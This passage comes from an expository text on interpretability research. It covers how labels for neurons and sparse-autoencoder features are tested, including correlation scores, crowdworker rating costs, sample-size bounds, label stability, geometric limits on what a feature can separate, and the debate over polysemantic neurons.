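Training fits a network's last layer to the category labels, so the neurons in that layer match their concepts far better than most hidden neurons do. The advantage of correlation could be larger or smaller in hidden layers, where nobody knows the correct labels.

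### Asking people about more than the top images

Computing the correlation requires judging whether the label fits each image, including the thousands that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026) that having people judge 50,000 images would cost about $600 for a single neuron and label. They reduced the cost in two ways.

The first was to show people the most informative images. An image matters most to the correlation if the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept are both far from their averages. The researchers knew the activation, and they used SigLIP, the image-and-text model behind some linear explanations, to guess whether the concept was present. They sampled images in proportion to the product of the two, with a fifth of the probability spread evenly over all images. To correct for the uneven sampling,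 they gave an image that was ten times as likely to appear a tenth of the weight. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

The second was to allow for mistakes by the online workers, who were wrong about 23% of the time. When a concept is rare, most yes ratings are mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 images show a concept, one worker judging them all would correctly mark about 8 and wrongly mark about 228. The researchers collected several ratings per image and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. If 5% of images show the concept, three yes ratings out of three give a probability of 66%, and two out of three give only 15%. A majority vote would count both as a certain yes. The Bayesian method needs about a third as many ratings as a majority vote.

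Together the two steps cut the study's cost about 40-fold, from around $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered 100 neurons each in a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, with five labels per neuron. For each label, three workers rated each of 180 images.

The labels came from five methods. Linear explanations, restricted here to one concept, fit the whole range of activations. CLIP-Dissect uses an image-and-text model to match concepts to a neuron, and INVERT picks the concept with the highest AUROC. The other two methods rely on large language models: Describe-and-Dissect, which describes a neuron's top images, and MAIA, which can also generate and edit images to test its hypotheses. The table gives the mean correlations, first with SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability in Bayes' rule and then with 5% for every image.

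| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | ResNet-50, 5% start | ViT-B/16, SigLIP start | ViT-B/16, 5% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Linear explanations rank first in every column. The researchers attribute this to their being the only method in the study designed to explain the full range of activations. They think the methods based on language models did poorly because top images led to overly specific labels, and because label quality varied more from neuron to neuron.

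The size of the lead is less certain. A SigLIP model also chose the concepts for the linear explanations, so a starting probability from SigLIP is likely to favour them. With a starting probability of 5% for every image, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks and is no longer statistically significant in either network. The research group also developed three of the five methods, including the two with the highest average scores.

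All the correlations are low. Even a correlation of 0.25 means that the label accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Errors by the workers lower the figures somewhat, but an automated version of the test, which replaced the workers with SigLIP, gave at most 0.30 for single-concept labels. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that such tests make it hard to separate the quality of a label from the interpretability of the unit. A score of 0.1 could mean that the method missed a good label or that no short label exists.

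### How many examples a test needs

A score from a sample of inputs can also be off by chance. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* calculates how large this error can be. For accuracy measured on n independent inputs, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With δ = 0.05, keeping the error within 0.05 takes about 740 inputs. The same formula applies to the other yes/no scores, but n counts only the inputs that the score uses. Precision uses the inputs in the activating set, recall uses the inputs with the concept, and IoU uses the inputs in either. AUROC has a similar formula that depends on how common the concept is. Here is the number of inputs each score needs when the neuron fires on 5% of inputs. The common concept covers 60% of the activating set, and the rare one falls almost entirely inside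 it.

| Score | Concept on 5% of inputs | Concept on 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 740 | 740 |
| IoU | 10,500 | 14,700 |
| Precision | 14,800 | 14,800 |
| Recall | 14,800 | 740,000 |
| AUROC | 15,500 | 740,000 |

In simulations of these two cases, recall and AUROC were much less reliable than precision and IoU for the rare concept. Accuracy had the smallest errors in both cases, but a precise estimate of accuracy is of little use when nearly any label for a rare concept scores close to 1.

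Choosing among many labels requires more inputs, since one of them may score well by luck. The bound allows for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidate labels instead of one, the number of inputs rises by a factor of only about 2.9. The winning label's true score is then within twice the margin of error of the best candidate's true score.

An error of 0.05 is too large for Network Dissection, where an IoU of 0.04 is enough for a label. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 25 times as many inputs, or about 370,000 for a single rare concept. The formula is conservative because it must hold for any true score. For a true IoU of 0.05, the usual sampling error is about a third of the bound. But neighbouring pixels usually carry the same label, so a million pixels from a few images provide much less evidence than a million independent pixels would.

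The guarantee also covers only new inputs from the same source as the probing dataset. Someone who labelled BERT's neurons using one collection of text could not have learned from the guarantee that the neurons would seem to represent something else in another.

### Would another sample give the same label?

The label chosen for a neuron can change from sample to sample if several candidates have similar scores, even when the chosen label's score is nearly the best. The same study's bootstrap experiments measured this variation by labelling each neuron on 100 resampled datasets.

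| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: runs that gave the most common label | 79% | 91% | 28% |
| CLIP-Dissect: runs that gave the most common label | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Some of this instability may be harmless, because the count treats near-synonyms as different labels. Labels also vary with the size of the dataset. With four sets of between 100 and 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "signage" twice, "merchandising" once and "slogan" once.

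The study proposes reporting a set of labels instead of a single one. The set starts with the most common label and adds the next most common until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The study also derives a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, but this holds only if the right label is among the candidates and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. Neither condition is easy to check for a hidden neuron. If Broden has no label for what a neuron detects, the set can be small and stable without containing a correct label.

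Network Dissection's labels for ViT-B/16 may be an example of this. They were the most stable in the table, but *Beyond Top Activations* found that Network Dissection's labels had a mean correlation of only 0.03 with the activations in its automated evaluation, which used different units from the same kind of network. If a label is chosen because its concept covers a convenient share of the pixels, resampling the same images will keep producing that label.

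## Sparse autoencoder features and the geometry of activating sets

Most of the labels tested so far described neurons, and many fitted poorly. Some researchers have responded by training sparse autoencoders, hoping that each feature will have a single meaning. These features are also exactly zero on most inputs, so zero is a natural threshold.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such autoencoders on a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. If x is the list of the neurons' activations on a token, the activation of feature i is

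f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a list of weights and b_i is a constant. The autoencoder reconstructs x by multiplying each feature's activation by a fixed direction for that feature and adding up the results. Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the activations.

The penalty produces the zeros. In the simplest case, one feature reproduces a value v with an activation a, and training minimizes (v − a)² + λa, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best activation is v − λ/2 if that is positive, and zero otherwise. With λ = 1, a value of 3 gives an activation of 2.5, but a value of 0.4 gives exactly zero, because the penalty for any positive activation would outweigh the improvement in the reconstruction.

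### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues' main autoencoder had 4,096 features, one of which responds to Arabic script. This concept is easy to test because Arabic characters have their own ranges of codes, so a program can label every token. The researchers scored each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in text generally, then compared the scores with the feature's activations.

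| Tokens | Share in Arabic script |
|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% |
| Feature barely active | 25% |
| Feature active at any level | 81% |
| Feature's activation above 5 | 98% |

They call the share in the last three rows *specificity*, which is the same as precision. At a threshold of zero, precision is 0.81, far higher than for most neurons in earlier sections. A higher threshold would be more precise, because three quarters of the weakest activations fall on tokens that the program does not count as Arabic.

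Bricken and colleagues suggest three reasons for these weak activations. The program may be wrong, since it doesn't count spaces and line breaks within Arabic text. The language model may not reliably recognize Arabic, because it is very weak and often receives an Arabic character as two separate tokens. Or the autoencoder may have too few features, so concepts without their own feature weakly activate others. A second model, trained from different initial weights, had a matching feature that was more precise at low activations, which suggests that at least some of the false positives are specific to one training run.

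The feature's activations have a correlation of 0.74 with the program's labels over 40 million tokens. For a rare concept, recall at a threshold of zero is at least about the square of this correlation, so the feature fires on at least about 55% of the Arabic tokens. Many of the misses follow a pattern. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. When a character spans two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the second.

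The sparsity penalty encourages features to split a concept's tokens between them, because two features that fire on the same token usually incur a larger penalty than one. Low recall is therefore common even for features with a clear meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them.

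Bricken and colleagues tested three more features in the same way. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

| Feature | Correlation with the program's labels | One reason they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The program misses sequences with spaces in them |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first half of split characters |
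| Base64 | 0.38 | The program also accepts hexadecimal codes, which have their own feature |

The DNA and base64 rows show that a low score can result from a badly defined concept as well as from a bad feature. The researchers acknowledge that they chose these four features because they were easy to analyse. For a broader check, one of them rated 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where a rating above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Higher activation ranges fitted a feature's label better than lower ones.

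### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs and use this definition to work out which concepts a feature could match. Here C is the concept and N_i is the activating set of feature i at a threshold of zero. Since one feature may not be enough, they also consider a group of features M, which counts as firing only when all its members do. The group's activating set θ_M is the intersection of its members' activating sets. They distinguish three ways a group can match a concept.

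| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The group fires on all of the concept | μ(C \ θ_M) = 0 |
| Separation | The group fires on all of the concept and on no other data | θ_M = C |
| Approximation | The same, but over every possible input and with an error of at most ε | ν(C Δ θ_M) ≤ ε |

The set C \ θ_M contains the members of C that the group misses, and C Δ θ_M contains those misses and the false alarms. The measure μ gives the share of the data in a set, and ν gives the set's share under a distribution that can include inputs unlike any in the data.

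Detection requires only perfect recall, so a feature that fires on everything detects every concept. Separation requires perfect recall and perfect precision. Approximation matters for inputs missing from the probing dataset. For example, if the dataset contains only dogs and fish, a feature can separate the dogs perfectly and still fire on chairs.

### One side of a flat boundary

A ReLU feature is active when w · x + b > 0. If x has two dimensions, the points where w · x + b = 0 form a line, and the feature is active on one side of it. In three dimensions they form a plane, and in 512 they form a flat boundary of 511 dimensions. Raising the threshold from zero to t has the same effect as subtracting t from b, which moves the boundary without turning it.

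This restricts what a feature can separate. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins. If D is the data outside the concept, Zhang and colleagues prove that one feature can separate C if and only if

Conv(C) ∩ closure(Conv(D)) = ∅

The hull of the members must not meet the hull of the non-members, including its edge. A point in both hulls would have a positive value of w · x + b because it is a weighted average of members, but it would also have a value of zero or less because it is a weighted average of non-members or a limit of such averages, which is a contradiction. If the hulls don't meet, a boundary halfway between their closest points separates them.

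Suppose a layer represents each image by two numbers, and that dogs lie in the middle of four other, equally common animals. The table gives the activations of two features.

| Animal | Position (x, y) | Feature A: ReLU(1 + x + y) | Feature B: ReLU(1 − x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Fox | (2, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Cat | (0, 2) | 3 | 0 |
| Wolf | (−2, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Bear | (0, −2) | 0 | 3 |

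Dogs lie halfway between foxes and wolves, so a feature's value on dogs before the ReLU is always the average of its values on foxes and wolves. A feature that fires on dogs must therefore also fire on foxes or wolves. Dogs also lie halfway between cats and bears, so the feature must fire on at least one of those too. Its precision for dogs therefore can't exceed 1/3, whatever the weights and threshold.

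Features A and B fire together only on dogs, so the combination identifies dogs perfectly, though each feature alone has an F1 of 0.5. A researcher who read the top examples of feature A would see foxes and cats and not suspect that it helps identify dogs. No feature in this layer could have only dogs at the top of its ranking.

Even a group can separate C only if no non-member lies inside the hull of C or on its edge. The concept "any of these animals except a dog" fails this test because dogs lie in the middle of the other four animals, so any group that fires on all four also fires on dogs.

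The theorems determine which features could exist, but not which ones training finds. They are also less restrictive in a layer with many dimensions. When each input is represented by 768 numbers, a flat boundary can split almost any 769 inputs into any two groups, even groups based on a meaningless label. Perfectly separating a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a feature matches a concept.

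In some autoencoders, the boundary of a feature's activating set is not a single flat surface. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k highest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' values. Suppose three features have the values 1, x + 2 and 2 − x, and k is 2. The first feature is active at x = −2 and x = 2, where one of the other values is 0, but not at x = 0, where both are 2. Its activating set has two separate pieces, which a single ReLU feature could not produce.

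### Tigers and cars

A researcher can start from a concept and look for features that cover it, or start from a feature and look for a concept that describes it. Zhang and colleagues call the first *concept learning* and the second *neuron interpretation*, and define a function for each:

- f(C) is the set of all features that fire on every member of C.
- g(M) is the set of all inputs on which every feature in M fires.

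In their example, f(Tiger) = {N₁, N₂, N₄}, but g(N₄) = Tiger ∪ Car. Someone looking for tiger features would be right to include N₄, and someone who began with N₄ would also be right to describe it as firing on tigers and cars.

Suppose N₁ fires on tigers and zebras, and N₂ on tigers and lions. All three features fire together only on tigers, so going from "tiger" to its features and back returns "tiger". But only N₄ fires on cars, so going from "car" to its features and back returns "tiger or car", which means these features can't express "car" on its own.

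The sets that do return to themselves form a *lattice*, a hierarchy ordered by inclusion. Here "tiger" lies below "tiger or zebra", "tiger or lion" and "tiger or car". Adding a feature to a group never enlarges the group's set, and enlarging a set never increases the number of features that cover it. The lattice shows which sets contain which, unlike the IoU of two units.

Zhang and colleagues used artificial data with overlapping concepts to measure how often matching concepts to features disagrees with matching features to concepts. They picked the best group of features for each concept, then labelled that group with the concept it matched best. For concepts whose features also covered the whole of another concept, the label differed from the original concept 83% of the time with ReLU autoencoders and 80% with Top-K. For concepts nested inside another's region, it differed less than 5%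 of the time.

The lattice showed a hierarchy even though the labels in this dataset had none. Features that covered a concept near the centre also covered most of its outer neighbours, and the reverse was less common. So when one feature's activating set contains another's, a researcher can't assume that the first feature has a broader meaning.

### Imagenette and Yelp

Zhang and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real data from Imagenette and Yelp. Imagenette has photographs in ten categories, such as chain saws and tench, a kind of fish. The Yelp data consists of sentences from reviews, each labelled with the review's rating of one to five stars. An existing network turned each photograph or sentence into lists of numbers for the autoencoders to reconstruct. For each concept, the researchers ranked the features by F1, then measured the F1 of the best feature alone, of the top two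 firing together, and so on up to the top 20.

| Concept | Autoencoder | F1, one feature | F1, best group | Features in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial concept surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Artificial concept surrounded by others | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Tench | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| One-star sentences | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

The surrounded concept behaves like the dogs in the example. Geometry probably doesn't explain why the best single feature did so poorly on tench, because tench was the easiest of the ten categories to separate from the rest with a flat boundary. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct its inputs without using category labels, so its training doesn't push any feature to separate tench from the other categories.

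The Yelp scores are less informative. If all five ratings were equally common, answering yes to every sentence would give an F1 of 0.33. Each sentence also has the rating of its whole review, so "We went on a Tuesday" may be labeled one-star, and no feature could match such labels closely.

The best group size depended on how many features were active at once. When few were active, each covered a different part of the concept, so requiring several to fire together excluded too many of the concept's members. When many were active, each was broad, and requiring more of them to fire together removed false alarms. Among ReLU autoencoders, a group gave the best score for 13 of the 15 concepts. But across both types of autoencoder, a single Top-K feature gave the best score for 12 of the 15. This fits the geometry, since a Top-K feature competes with many others to be active, which can give it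 a complicated boundary even if its label is simple.

### First letters in Gemma

Another experiment used 36 existing autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, with the first letter of a token as the concept. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature with the smallest activating set among those that fire on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of the chosen features roughly matched their letter.

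Most of the features were too broad. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to the letter near the start of a token, not just as the first letter. But the researchers couldn't find a rule that described the feature exactly. Their rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A test on a limited sample would have made this label look almost perfect.

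Features also missed tokens that they should have covered. In one autoencoder, the feature for "s" failed to fire on 682 tokens beginning with "s", and a feature for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them. Researchers call this *absorption* and usually describe it as the feature for a narrow concept firing in place of the feature for a broader concept that contains it. Here neither activating set contained the other, because the "st" feature also fired on "estanding", which does not begin with "s". The same was true of nearly all the features that fired in place of a letter's feature.

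Some overlaps had a clear meaning that neither feature had alone. For example, one feature fired on forms of "add" and another on verbs related to sorting. Both fired on "add", "insert" and "delete", and a simple rule described this overlap with an F1 of 0.94. Simple rules fitted 31% of such overlaps well, while others seemed to have no meaning.

### Muddled, or without a name?

A feature that activates on both tigers and cars looks polysemantic. A famous real example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have usually concluded that such neurons mix unrelated concepts, and this mixing is the main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

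Nick Cammarata, who also worked on the GPT-4 labelling study, disputes this in *Neural networks are already clean* (2026). As Zhang and colleagues describe the argument, neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. On this view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a shape that cat faces and car fronts share, and a neuron can start with one core pattern and develop related ones from it. If so, researchers could study neurons directly, without an autoencoder.

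*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, defends the usual view that a neuron responding to both cats and cars is polysemantic. It argues that if the neuron represented something like sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. It reports that researchers have run experiments of this kind and found that such neurons respond only to cats and cars. This is good evidence against sleekness but weaker evidence against a shared shape, because snakes and ferrets don't look much like the front of a car. A fairer test would use objects that have the proposed shape but are neither cats nor cars.

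There are also reasons to expect some neurons to be truly mixed. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that word perfectly but splits its prediction among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even if the two contexts have nothing in common. Shi and colleagues note that a layer can also have polysemantic neurons when it keeps its concepts in perfectly distinct directions, if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

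Zhang and colleagues think that the two readings of the cat-and-car neuron don't conflict, because their definition counts the neuron's activating set as a concept even if people have no word for it. They compare such sets to the machine-only concepts that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 and suggested inventing new words for.

This answer is too permissive, because if every set of inputs is a concept, even a neuron that fired on a random list of pictures would have one. Cammarata's claim of a shared shape is stronger, because a shared shape should predict which new pictures activate the neuron, while a list of cats and cars predicts nothing about other objects. Whether a neuron's inputs share a pattern therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may differ between neurons. Mu and Andreas's unit for cradles, buses and fire escapes appeared to have a shared pattern, vertical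 rails, but many of their other units did not.

### Do labels hold at lower activations?

Geometry may partly explain why weak activations often fit a label less well. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature might lie at a slight angle to the direction it should have. Suppose the angle is 15° and b is zero. An input of length 10 in the right direction gets an activation of 10 cos 15°, or 9.7. An unrelated input of the same length, in the perpendicular direction that the feature tilts towards, gets 10 sin 15°, or 2.6. The top examples would all fit the label, but the weaker ones would include unrelated inputs. A threshold of 3 would remove these inputs, along with any weak instances of the concept.

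Weak activations can also be part of the same concept as strong ones. In InceptionV1, edges and angles weakly activate neurons that detect curves. *Curve Detectors* describes these responses as a natural extension of how the network detects curves, not as a second meaning. A label can therefore be less precise at low activations even when the unit isn't polysemantic.

Labelling methods increasingly look beyond the top examples. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) label features similar to those of sparse autoencoders. They consider top examples a sensible choice for neurons, whose activations are noisy, but want a feature's label to reflect its whole range of activations. They divide each feature's activations into 20 bins and sample 100 examples, weighting each activation by 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of activations in its bin. A bin with 1,000 times as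 many activations as another then gets only about twice as many examples, so the sample includes rare strong activations along with weaker ones. They also group the examples by what caused the feature to fire, and label each group separately before combining the descriptions.

Even high activations can fall into separate groups. *NeuronScope* broke down the text that activates one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and found several well-separated clusters of meaning. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites similar findings and suggests that a few other neurons that fire at the same time could identify each cluster. If so, a neuron with several meanings could still help identify one of them precisely, much as features A and B together identify dogs.

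Tests of labels have been slower to change. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the GPT-4 scoring method to sparse autoencoders for images. A language model writes a label from captions of five of the ten images that most activate a feature, then predicts activations on the other five and on five random images. A feature is usually at or near zero on random images, so this mainly tests whether the label is good enough to distinguish the strongest activations from little or no activation. A label that fails at moderate activations could still get a high score.

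Chiaburu and colleagues also found that this score didn't correlate with standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, and that those measures didn't correlate with each other. Good reconstruction or high sparsity therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature's label is right, even for its top images.
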